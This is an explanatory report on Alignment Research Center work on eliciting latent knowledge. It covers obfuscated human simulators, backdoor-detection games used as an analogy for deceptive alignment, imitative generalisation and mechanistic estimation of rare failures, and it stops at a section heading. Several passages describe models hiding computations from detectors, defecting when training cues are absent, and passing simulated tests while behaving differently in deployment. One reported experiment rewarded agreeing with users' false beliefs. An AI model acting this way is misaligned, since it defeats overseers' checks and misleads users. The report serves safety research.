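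The Alignment Research Center used this possibility against entries in its 2022 competition that tried to recognise a human simulator by its resemblance to a model of human behaviour. Such a test could check whether the reporter's activations help a second network predict what people will do, measure how small a change would turn the reporter into a good predictor of people, or look for structural similarities between the reporter and such a predictor. ARC's counterexample is an obfuscated human simulator. It gives the same answers as before, but recovering its model of people would take more work than training a new one from scratch, so none of these tests would detect it. ARC added that much simpler forms of obfuscation would defeat each of the concrete proposals.

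That addition matters because a developer can also penalise length. In the earlier invented example, a human simulator took 10 million units to describe and a direct translator for a complicated predictor took 50 million. The simulator would still be shorter if obfuscation tripled its length to 30 million, but at ten times its length, or 100 million, a penalty on complexity would favour the translator. The known constructions of iO add far too much length for the simulator to remain the simpler option, so the counterexample is more plausible with a disguise that adds little length and happens to defeat the test in use.

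Another limitation is that the definition of iO covers only programs with identical behaviour, whereas a human simulator and a direct translator give different answers when a thief has tampered with the camera. So iO explains why a test for human-like reasoning could miss an obfuscated simulator, but it does not by itself show that an overseer could not tell whether they have an honest or a dishonest program when given a case on which the two disagree.

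### What ARC proved about detection

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a formal version of that situation in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. A backdoor makes a model behave differently on a rare input, called the trigger. They were interested in backdoors as a stand-in for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates while subtle cues suggest it is in training and stops when those cues are missing.

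The argument uses a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function $f$, which answers 0 or 1. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a second function $f^*$ that gives the opposite answer to $f$ on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can examine the function's full description and run it on as many samples as time allows.

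The random trigger makes it possible for the defender to do better than guessing. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could pick any two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, so the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

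where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, it is roughly comparable to the number of weights. The constants in the proof give a winning probability of at least about $1 - 15d\varepsilon$. If $d$ is 1,000 and the two functions differ on one input in a million, the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. If they differ on one in 10,000, the bound promises nothing better than a coin toss.

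The defender wins by training several functions, each on a new limited sample of the suspect function's answers, and taking a majority vote of their outputs on the suspect input. Since $f$ and $f^*$ rarely differ, most samples contain no sign of the backdoor, so the trained functions tend to behave like $f$. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output, the defender flags the input.

The version in the proof takes exponential time, so no defender could run it in practice. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. They also show that hidden behaviour in Boolean circuits of realistic size can be made undetectable if iO and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. No efficient defender would then do noticeably better than chance, even when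 shown the trigger. This result is stronger than the password example, in which anyone who had the secret string could run the program and see it respond.

The proof concerns circuits with no limit on their depth, but Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A single pass through a network with a fixed number of layers is closer to a shallow circuit, although a language model that writes thousands of words of reasoning makes many passes in sequence.

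### Reading the mechanism

Copying a suspect model is also a poor defence against deceptive alignment. The deceptive behaviour comes from training rather than from an attacker, so a developer who trains a copy in a similar way may end up with the same problem. When the model defects would also depend on its reasoning about its circumstances, not on a random draw. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* concedes that the copying strategy seems to rely on this flaw in the analogy.

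Christiano and colleagues found a different kind of defence for decision trees, which answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until they reach a leaf with the answer on it. The defender follows the suspect input to its leaf and flags the input if the leaf is unusually deep. A tree that makes an exception for one rare input usually needs a deep leaf, but random inputs seldom reach one. The probability that a random input reaches a given leaf at depth 30 is one in $2^{30}$, or about one in a billion. Even if a tree has 1,000 leaves, fewer than one in a million random inputs reach a depth of 30 or more. The defence relies on seeing how the tree reached its answer. It takes no longer than answering the question once, and it needs no copies or samples.

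They call such a defence mechanistic. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes mechanistic defences as this game's counterpart to the explanations that ARC hopes to find for neural networks.

But decision trees are unusually easy to read. For formulas built from AND and OR, a defender might try the same idea by checking whether any gate receives a combination of inputs that would be rare for random data. Thomas Read, whom Christiano and colleagues credit, found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from a simple formula on a single input, yet every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare event obvious, so a defender who did that first might succeed. The example uses no cryptography, and it supports ARC's claim that fairly simple disguises can defeat a particular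 test.

### Whether gradient descent obfuscates

These results are about which programs can exist. Developers work with networks produced by gradient descent, and nobody has shown that gradient descent produces anything like an obfuscated circuit. Christiano and colleagues agree that their own construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training. They think it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense, and they note that reverse-engineering networks is still an unsolved research problem.

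Training probably would not find real cryptography. A program with 127 of the 128 bits of a secret key right usually performs no better than one with none right, so gradient descent has no slope to follow towards the complete key. Obfuscation also uses weights and computing time, and an ordinary loss function does not reward a model for being hard to read.

A developer can accidentally train a reporter to hide what it computes. Suppose a penalty applies whenever a detector finds a model of human judgement inside the reporter. Training could lower the penalty by making the reporter honest, or by changing the network so that the detector misses the model of human judgement. The hiding need not be cryptographically secure, because it only has to defeat one detector. An overseer can avoid this pressure by using the detector without training against its output, but then needs another way to correct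 any problems it finds.

In experiments on today's models, probes and decoders recovered enough planted secrets to show that those models were not fully obfuscated, but every technique mostly failed on the secret-word models. These failures are weak evidence for the cryptographic claim, because they may only mean that nobody has found the right tool, whereas iO implies that for some programs no efficient tool exists.

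ARC answers the objection by arguing that a safety method should not depend on training happening to produce readable networks. It treats training as an adversary because any particular limit on what training might do could turn out to be unrealistic. The strongest practical reason for this caution is that an overseer cannot easily tell when a network is no longer readable. If a decoder finds no sign of theft in the SmartVault's predictor, there may be no theft to find, or the predictor may represent the theft in a form that the decoder cannot read. The overseer cannot tell which from the decoder's past successes on readable models.

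This is a good argument against treating a readout as a guarantee, but a readout can still be useful. An overseer who finds evidence of a theft can act on it even if the same method would miss other thefts. A developer could also refuse to use any model whose behaviour they cannot account for, but today that would rule out every large network.

The cryptographic results show that no efficient method can succeed on every possible model. They do not establish what share of trained models a method would fail on, which could be close to zero or close to one. The Alignment Research Center fairly describes standard analysis of adversarially obfuscated weights as hopeless in the worst case. But it goes further than the results allow when it suggests that extracting all the facts from "the finished model" would be completely infeasible, as though this held for models in general.

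People can also obfuscate a model on purpose. A company that receives finished weights from a supplier it doesn't trust has no reason to assume that they came from ordinary training alone. It therefore can't rely on what gradient descent tends to do, and a capable supplier might one day deliver the worst case.

### An observer who was there earlier

All of these results concern an observer who receives a finished program with no record of how it was made. Someone who watched the author set up the password checker could have written down the 128 bits of $s$ before the author hashed them, but someone who arrives afterwards needs about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ guesses on average. The definition of iO is limited in the same way, because the distinguisher receives the obfuscator's output but not the program that went in or the random choices made along the way. In ARC's backdoor proof, the attacker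 relies on a secret key, and Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger.

A developer who trains a model has much of this earlier information. ARC concludes that using it could perhaps make detection feasible even in the worst case, but has not proved this. One possible next step listed in its post on backdoors is a version of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's whole computation.

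The comparison with the key may also be too favourable. An obfuscator starts from a readable program, which an observer can read before it is obfuscated. Gradient descent starts from random weights and might gradually assemble a fact directly in a form that nobody can read. With no readable copy to write down, an observer would have to use the updates and the data behind them to work out what the model had learned.

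## Learning a human-readable account of the facts during training

In 2020 Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed "learning the prior", a way to capture facts during training in a form that people can read. Besides adjusting a network's weights, developers would use the data to search for a document, $z$, that people find plausible and that helps them predict the data. People who have read $z$ would then answer the questions that matter, and a model would learn to imitate them. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) described a simplified version.

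A prior is the set of probabilities someone gives to hypotheses before seeing the data. A neural network has an implicit prior because gradient descent tends to favour some functions over others. Christiano worried that this prior differs from a thoughtful person's.

In Barnes's example, the people labelling photographs of dogs know what dogs are but don't know the names of the breeds. Every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in later photographs stand on grass. The rule "white pixels in the bottom half mean husky" fits the training photographs as well as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", and a network might learn either. A person would find the first rule absurd even without knowing what a husky looks like.

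### The objective

Let $D$ be the training set, $x$ a photograph, $y$ its label and $P_H$ the probability that a human would assign. The developer searches for

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

The first term measures how plausible people find $z$. The second measures how well someone who takes $z$ as given can predict the labels. If the examples are independent given $z$, then by Bayes' rule $z^*$ is the document a person would consider most probable after studying the whole dataset. Nobody has to study the whole dataset, though, because each human judgement concerns one document or one photograph.

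People cannot judge every candidate, so the developer trains one model to imitate their judgements of plausibility and another to imitate their predictions given $z$. As the search reaches new documents, the developer collects human judgements about them and retrains both models. People then use $z^*$ to label a random sample of the new photographs. The developer trains a final model to imitate this labelling and uses it to label the rest.

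Suppose the training set has 100 huskies on snow and 100 greyhounds on grass, and that a person following a rule assigns 95% probability to the label the rule recommends.

| Candidate $z$ | Log of human prior | Log probability of the 200 labels | Total | Answer for a husky on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like | −4.6 | −10.3 | −14.9 | husky |
| White ground means husky | −11.5 | −10.3 | −21.8 | greyhound |
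| Huskies are tall and very skinny | −4.6 | −599.1 | −603.8 | greyhound |

The third description sounds as reasonable as the first to someone who doesn't know the breed, but it gets every training photograph wrong. The snow rule loses only because people find it implausible, and that disadvantage of 6.9 doesn't grow with the dataset. If the snow rule let people predict the labels with 99% confidence instead of 95%, it would gain about 8.2 over 200 photographs and overtake the first description. The search would then need to find a better document, such as one that describes the dog and adds that the huskies in this collection were photographed in winter. People who read it could use the snow in the training photographs and ignore it elsewhere.

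A reader asked whether the final model's own prior would bring the original problem back. Christiano answered that the final model only has to label photographs from the same pool that people sampled, and a developer can collect as many human labels from that pool as needed. This ensures good answers only on average. Suppose people label $N$ photographs and the model labels $10N$ more. If the model gave disastrous answers at random, at a rate of one in $10N$, it would have about a 90% chance of giving no disastrous answers during training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano accepted this and treats rare failures as a separate problem. He pointed out that without $z$, the developer might not even be able to tell which answers were bad.

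### What the overseer would gain

Imitative generalisation trains a model to imitate people, as a human simulator does, but it first gives those people what the data can teach.

In the refrigerant example, the training data might include measurements of many compounds in the atmosphere. People could predict those measurements better if they were told that certain chlorine compounds survive long enough to reach the ozone layer and destroy it, so the search would favour a $z$ that contained that statement. The company's chemists could then apply the statement to the new compound. If $z$ held everything that an ordinary network would have learned from the same data, the overseer would be epistemically competitive, a property that Christiano intended ascription universality to make precise.

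Under this method, the search favors solutions that put the facts in $z$ and nowhere else. One reader worried that the model imitating people's predictions would learn the facts instead. Christiano replied that this model's loss depends on matching what people would say given $z$, so knowing more about the data than they do would not lower its loss.

A developer could instead train a predictor to explain its forecasts and penalise explanations that sound suspicious. But the predictor could give explanations that don't match how it makes its forecasts. In imitative generalisation, people make the predictions using $z$, so a $z$ that sounds good but leaves out what matters will score badly.

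### Accounts too large to read

Christiano first imagined $z$ as a few pages of background material, such as methods of forecasting and estimates of important quantities. It could include uncertain estimates, such as that each infected person in an epidemic infects between two and three others. A few pages cannot hold what a large network learns, so he also considered a $z$ the size of a library.

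No overseer could read the whole library $z$, but two AI systems could debate what to predict about $x$ if everything in it were true. The human judge would read only the short passages they quoted. With iterated amplification, people would divide the question among many copies of a model, each of which would consult a small part of $z$. If $z$ were too long to write out, another model could produce any requested passage, or represent $z$ as a tree in which slightly simpler objects explain each object, down to objects a person can read.

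The debaters could also consult the training data directly, but some answers depend on patterns spread across the whole dataset. To debate such a question, they might have to work through all of the data again, perhaps at several points in the argument, whereas a good $z$ would let them do that work once.

*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review, observes that predicting a single label may require only a small part of $z$, but the prior depends on all of it. Two claims can each be plausible but absurd together, so people cannot score the passages separately and add up the results. A partial solution is to ask people only whether a proposed change makes $z$ more or less plausible, with AI systems helping them check. A change to one passage can still conflict with another a million pages away.

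People may also be poor judges of plausibility, which is one reason they need science. Defenders of the method reply that science works mainly by collecting evidence, which the second term of the objective already accounts for. People would still have to choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well, and in those cases the method can be no better than their judgement.

### Weights that people can read

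Text is also hard to search, because gradient descent cannot adjust words in small steps. Some knowledge may also take far too many words to express. Barnes thinks it would probably be much harder to teach someone dog breeds by describing them than by showing examples. For protein folding, which people have not learned to judge by eye, it is even less clear what $z$ should contain.

She therefore considers making $z$ a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as "neuron 327 indicates dog ears". The search would adjust the weights and notes together. People could leave some parts unexplained and still use them. A blind labeller could run the network's detectors for ears, tails and fluffy coats instead of following instructions for calculating edges from pixels, as a purely written $z$ would require.

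The notes could be wrong. If the network contains a snow detector and a note calls it a husky detector, people who trust the note will still label every training photograph correctly. The human prior is supposed to prevent this, because people can also inspect the connections. Someone who sees that the "husky" neuron responds only to snow, and not to ears, tail or coat, can reject the note as implausible. Barnes acknowledges that nobody knows what notes would let a person understand a computation well enough to extract all the knowledge in it.

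This version is close to "microscope AI", an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Developers would train a network, work out what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves without running the network to make decisions. Barnes reports that the team behind OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what individual neurons respond to, learned a lot about dog breeds from it.

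Imitative generalisation is supposed to avoid the second step by searching for a readable object from the start. But Barnes suggests starting the search from a network already trained on the data. The notes must then explain weights that ordinary training produced, which involves much of the same difficulty as reading a finished model.

About a year after his original post, Christiano wrote that $z$ would probably have to resemble the ordinary network in structure. He expected it to be roughly as large as the network's weights, and said that this might in some sense only restate the original problem. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, also thought in 2022 that $z$ would probably end up as weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that imitative generalisation might then reduce to microscope AI. ARC's later plan avoids the problem by dropping the requirement that people be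 able to read what it extracts.

### When the best account has no diamonds in it

Christiano and colleagues considered what would happen in the SmartVault if all these technical problems were solved. They treated $z$ as a change to the Bayes net people use to reason about the vault. The search would find the change that lets people predict the footage best, and people would then use the improved net to operate the vault and label what happened. This was their answer to the worry that gradient descent might discover things much faster than people and AI assistants could by ordinary science.

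But the net that predicts best might have no variable for diamonds or thieves. For example, it might make long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual believes. People who adopted such a net could predict the footage without knowing how to tell whether the diamond was in the vault. Alternatively, $z$ might keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to, which would be worse if nobody noticed. So people need to be able to connect $z$ to the things they care about when they make decisions, as well as follow each step in it.

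Christiano and colleagues compare this situation to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. Working out that code from scratch might take people tens of thousands of years. If they had the code and could watch it run, they might need only a few years to find the part that corresponds to a diamond, and the match might seem obvious once they saw it. Turning this hope into a training method would require defining a correct match. Otherwise, a search for a reporter that connects the net to human concepts could again find a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues doubt that a clean mismatch with human physics is likely, and worry more about knowledge too messy to divide into recognisable concepts.

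Christiano and colleagues still saw a use for imitative generalisation alongside penalties on the reporter. A reporter that does well under such penalties might contain a direct translator mixed with shortcuts, such as answering "safe" as soon as it is clear that the owner will believe the diamond is safe. If people had to score well on the same task with the help of a readable $z$, the translation and the shortcuts might appear in $z$ as separate items, and people could discard the shortcuts. They thought it less likely than not that they could improve the penalties enough to force a bad reporter to contain a translator at all. They also noted that writing the shortcuts in a form people can use might be less efficient than leaving them inside a network.

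### The cost, and the closest experiment

This method has difficulty meeting ELK's limit on computation. Christiano expected that finding $z$ might be much harder than fitting a network directly. The model that imitates people must also predict what they would say given many different versions of $z$, and its training has to keep pace with the search. To reduce the computation, he suggested that the model need only be accurate for documents close to the current $z$, and that a model trained on the changes people propose could guide the search. Even then, the forecasts might be worse than those of a person who had practised on the data for years.

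In 2020 Christiano was fairly optimistic about the engineering. Barnes described imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes her saying in a 2021 interview that no version she had in mind seemed likely to work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists imitative generalisation as an option in case better human oversight is not enough.

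No one seems to have published a direct test of the method. The closest experiment is probably *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and colleagues, 2026), which stores what a model learns in written instructions instead of weights. One language model attempts a task and receives a reward. A second reads the attempts and rewards, then writes better instructions for the first. The experimenters keep the instructions that work best. One reader noticed the resemblance to imitative generalisation and knew of no other experiments on the idea.

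Biddulph and colleagues used three tasks whose rewards a model could exploit. One task rewarded the model for agreeing with users' false beliefs if the users had trusted AI advice before, and for correcting those beliefs if the users were sceptical. The resulting instructions told the model in plain English to check the user's history and respond accordingly. Instructions that led to frequent exploitation usually described it. The written reasoning of models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, mentioned exploitation less consistently. Deleting the passages about exploitation from the instructions made exploitation less frequent and generally kept the legitimate improvements, although leftover phrases sometimes still encouraged it.

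The experimenters designed the flaws themselves, and no human judged whether the instructions were plausible, so the experiment tests only part of Christiano's idea. The results suggest that learning in a readable form can reduce performance. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Showing the second model examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap, but Biddulph and colleagues think some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words.

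Written instructions can also omit behaviour that the model would show without them. In an early version of a word-game task, the model was supposed to criticise its own answers, but it often skipped this step even before any optimisation. Skipping the step already earned a higher reward, so the instructions did not have to include this behaviour.

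## Estimating a model's behaviour from its weights

In ARC's current plan, an algorithm uses an explanation extracted from a network to estimate a number, such as how often the network will do something catastrophic. ARC calls this algorithm a mechanistic estimator. Unlike in imitative generalisation, people do not need to read what is extracted, so the explanation can be as large as the network and just as hard to follow. So far ARC has built such estimators mainly for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything.

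### Why test runs are not enough

The usual way to estimate how often a model misbehaves is to run it many times. Let $M(x)$ be what the model does with input $x$, and let $C$ be a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The developer wants the average of $C(M(x))$ over the inputs the model will receive. Monte Carlo sampling draws $N$ of these inputs at random, runs the model on each and averages the detector's outputs.

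Suppose the system that operates the SmartVault would let a thief in on one night in a billion. A million simulated nights have about a 0.1% chance of including such a night, so the developer will almost certainly see no failures. A million nights without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visiting physicist's account, explains that if billions of people use a model for years, its developer may want a failure probability nearer $10^{-30}$, and nobody can run enough tests to confirm that.

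The calculation also assumes that the simulated nights resemble the real ones. If the system can recognise simulations and behaves well in them, it will pass every simulated test, however many are run, and the limit of three in a million will not apply to real nights.

Knowing how a failure comes about can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate its probability. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the catastrophe has a probability of $10^{-18}$. A developer who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million samples in all and multiply them, whereas sampling the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$. The estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent.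 If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not have a full definition of "mechanistic". In his 2026 overview for ARC, Mike Winer, a physicist who works with the organisation, gives the working rule that a mechanistic estimate must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Under this rule, a low loss on 100 random inputs is no reason to expect a low average loss. The rule also applies to the network's parts, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples cannot be assumed to hold in general. It also forbids deriving a complicated object from the weights and then sampling that object instead.

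Winer also describes a mechanistic method more loosely, as one that breaks a network into pieces that are too simple to be dangerous alone and that cannot combine to do harm. The second condition is needed because a group of neurons can be deceptive even though no single neuron can.

His worked example comes from number theory. The Liouville function $\lambda(i)$ depends on how many prime factors $i$ has, counting repeats. Its value is $+1$ when that count is even and $-1$ when it is odd. For instance, $12 = 2 \times 2 \times 3$ has three, so $\lambda(12) = -1$. The task is to estimate the average

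$$S = \frac{1}{2^{30}} \sum_{i=1}^{2^{30}} \lambda(i)$$

Suppose somebody computes $\lambda$ for 100 of these numbers and gets $+1$ for 60 of them and $-1$ for 40. Sampling gives an estimate of $20/100 = 0.2$. Winer's mechanistic estimator starts from two assumptions. One is that $\lambda$ is $+1$ about half the time, which gives a starting estimate of zero. The other is that values of $\lambda$ at different numbers are uncorrelated, so the 100 known values are no guide to the remaining billion or so. The estimator therefore adds only what those 100 contribute to the sum:

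$$\frac{60 - 40}{2^{30}} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-8}$$

Both methods use the same 100 values, and either may choose them at random. Winer allows an estimator to use randomness to decide what to check, as long as it does not treat the checked cases as representative.

If $\lambda$ behaved like a series of coin tosses, the true average would typically lie about $1/\sqrt{2^{30}}$, or $3 \times 10^{-5}$, from zero. The mechanistic estimate would typically be wrong by about that much, and an estimate from 100 samples by about 0.1. Nearly all of the mechanistic estimator's accuracy comes from its assumptions rather than from the 100 checks.

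Mathematicians have proved the first assumption, in the sense that the share of numbers with $\lambda = +1$ approaches one half as the range grows. Nobody has proved the second. The Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, is equivalent to the claim that the sum of $\lambda$ up to $N$ grows hardly faster than $\sqrt{N}$, as a sum of coin tosses would. If true, it would justify an estimate near zero, but Winer goes a little too far in saying that the second assumption would follow from it. The values aren't literally independent, since $\lambda(6)$ always equals $\lambda(2) \times \lambda(3)$. Winer means "uncorrelated" in a subjective sense, as the best bet of a smart gambler with limited computing time.

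An estimator of this kind can go badly wrong. Suppose we replace $\lambda$ with a program that returns $+1$ for every input but keep the same two assumptions. After 100 checks the estimator would return $100/2^{30}$, while sampling would return the correct answer, 1. ARC accepts this error because it believes that whenever a program always returns $+1$, there is a short explanation why, and that a good estimator would return 1 given that explanation. Sampling gets the right answer without finding the reason, and ARC doesn't want to rely on that kind of inference when a model may have learned to look safe.

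### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a benchmark for its estimators, which is to do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this is always possible. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$ that receives a context $c$ and a random input $x$. The quantity to estimate is the average output over $x$ for a given $c$. The principle states:

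- for every architecture $M$, there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$ such that
- for every set of weights $\theta$, there is an explanation $\pi$, at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, such that
- for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the estimator is mechanistic, takes no more time than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

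If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, the estimator can take as long as about 10,000 runs, and its average squared error must be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance of a single run. Averaging 10,000 random runs would achieve the same error.

The estimator is chosen before the weights, so nobody can tailor it to one network, while the explanation $\pi$ may depend on the weights. ARC's first attempt at the principle had no context $c$, so $\pi$ could simply contain the answer. A random context prevents this because $\pi$ then has to help with too many questions to list the answers in advance.

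Another version requires an algorithm that finds $\pi$ while the network trains. Winer also gives an average-case version, which requires only that some mechanistic estimator match sampling on average over random instances of an architecture. ARC's published results so far mostly concern this weaker version.

The Alignment Research Center motivates the principle with a circuit that takes 100 input bits and returns 0 or 1. A rough calculation suggests that its average output is 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that a discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause that an explanation could identify. Perhaps several gates reuse the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to produce a 1. The explanation would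 then specify which bits matter, and the estimator would check their combinations. If it had time to check only 512, it would assume that half of the rest produce a 1.

In that last case the estimator would do only slightly better than sampling, so ARC conjectures only that an estimator can match sampling. But matching sampling isn't enough for rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has probability $p$, sampling with $N$ runs has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/N$. An estimator that always answers "zero" has a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below about $1/N$. So when the budget is too small for sampling to find the failure, always answering "zero" meets the benchmark despite being useless. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in every case would greatly outperform sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure to exploit, but the principle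 doesn't imply this.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calls the conjecture bold. If the conjecture is true, somebody could, for example, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies, without having them play. Nobody can formally prove or refute the conjecture until "mechanistic" has a definition.

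### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues tested the average-case version on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then applies an activation function, usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Every layer has the same number of units, $n$, called the width. The weights are random, and the inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The estimator receives one network's weights and has to estimate that network's average output over these inputs. Most earlier theory of random networks instead fixed the input and averaged over networks.

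The first layer is easy. A unit with weights $w_j$ computes $z = \sum_j w_j x_j$. Since the inputs are independent and normal, $z$ is normal too, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2 = \sum_j w_j^2$. Its average after ReLU is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z,0)] = \int_0^\infty z\, \frac{e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, dz = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399\,\sigma$$

This is exact, and finding it doesn't require running the network. A similar integral gives the variance after ReLU, about $0.341\,\sigma^2$.

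The next layer is harder. Suppose the first layer has two units, one with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and the other with weights 0.8 and −0.6. Both have $\sigma = 1$, so each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341 after ReLU. Their covariance before ReLU is $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$, which for normal variables makes them independent. A second-layer unit that adds the two outputs therefore has mean $\mu = 0.798$ and variance 0.682, or $\sigma = 0.826$. If we treat this sum as normal, its average after ReLU is

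$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) \approx 0.871$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The right answer is 0.798. Neither of the two outputs can be negative, so their sum can't be either, and the second ReLU changes nothing.

The estimate is wrong because the sum isn't normally distributed. Statistics called cumulants can describe how it differs. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order ones are the variances and covariances, third-order ones measure lopsidedness and its equivalent for groups of three units, and so on. For a normal distribution, every cumulant beyond the second order is zero. Cumulant propagation carries all the cumulants up to a chosen order $K$ through the network, one layer at a time. Weighted sums change them according to a simple exact rule.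 For ReLU, the algorithm substitutes a series of polynomials and keeps the terms that matter most. Its estimate is the mean at the output.

Wide networks suit this method. When a unit adds 256 contributions, some positive and some negative, the distribution of the sum is usually much closer to normal than it is for the sum of two contributions in the example. Each further order of cumulants then corrects a smaller error.

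ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but Wu and colleagues found that the obvious version is not accurate enough. The covariance of two units after ReLU can be written as a series in powers of their covariance before it. At width 256, the covariance before ReLU is typically around $1/\sqrt{256} = 1/16$, so its powers shrink quickly and the estimator can drop the later terms. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Dropping the later terms in that case leaves a large error, so Wu and colleagues separately calculate the terms in which a unit appears more than once. For odd $K$, they also track one extra number that summarises part of the next order. When they removed both corrections, the error no longer fell as the width increased.

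### Comparison with sampling

Higher orders are more accurate but take more computation. At width 256, a full table of cumulants has about 65,000 entries at the second order, 17 million at the third and 4 billion at the fourth. For $K$ of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues store the highest-order table in compressed form, which makes the algorithm roughly $n$ times faster without changing its answer.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. The basic algorithm matches this, and the compressed one takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, if the target error is small enough ($\varepsilon^2$ no larger than about $1/n^2$). The proofs cover polynomial activation functions, which do not include ReLU, but Wu and colleagues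 believe they could extend the proofs.

Their experiments did use ReLU. At width 256, the compressed versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) and by a factor of about 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. The experimenters used the average of about 17 billion runs of each network as the correct answer.

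The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that in some cases the best algorithms reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. However, they often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the code.

The results on rare events bear more directly on safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the unit's value exceeded 3, so that the average became a small probability. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. Its relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than one in 5,695, or about two in a million. With the same amount of computation, sampling does worse than always guessing zero, which has a relative error of 100%. The algorithm beat the other methods they tried until the probabilities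 were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695. Those probabilities are still far above $10^{-30}$, and a large value in a random network is a much simpler event than a plan to rob a vault.

A developer can also train a network by gradient descent on such estimates, because they are differentiable. Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples.

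Estimators from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have matched sampling on some other random problems. One is to estimate how likely a random direction is to fall on the positive side of every plane in a random set. ARC's estimator considers the planes one at a time and keeps a polynomial that approximates the result so far. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies related methods to random logical formulas and to the permanent, a quantity calculated from a random grid of numbers. These results support the principle, but they all concern averages over random instances, which have no learned structure to explain.

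### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

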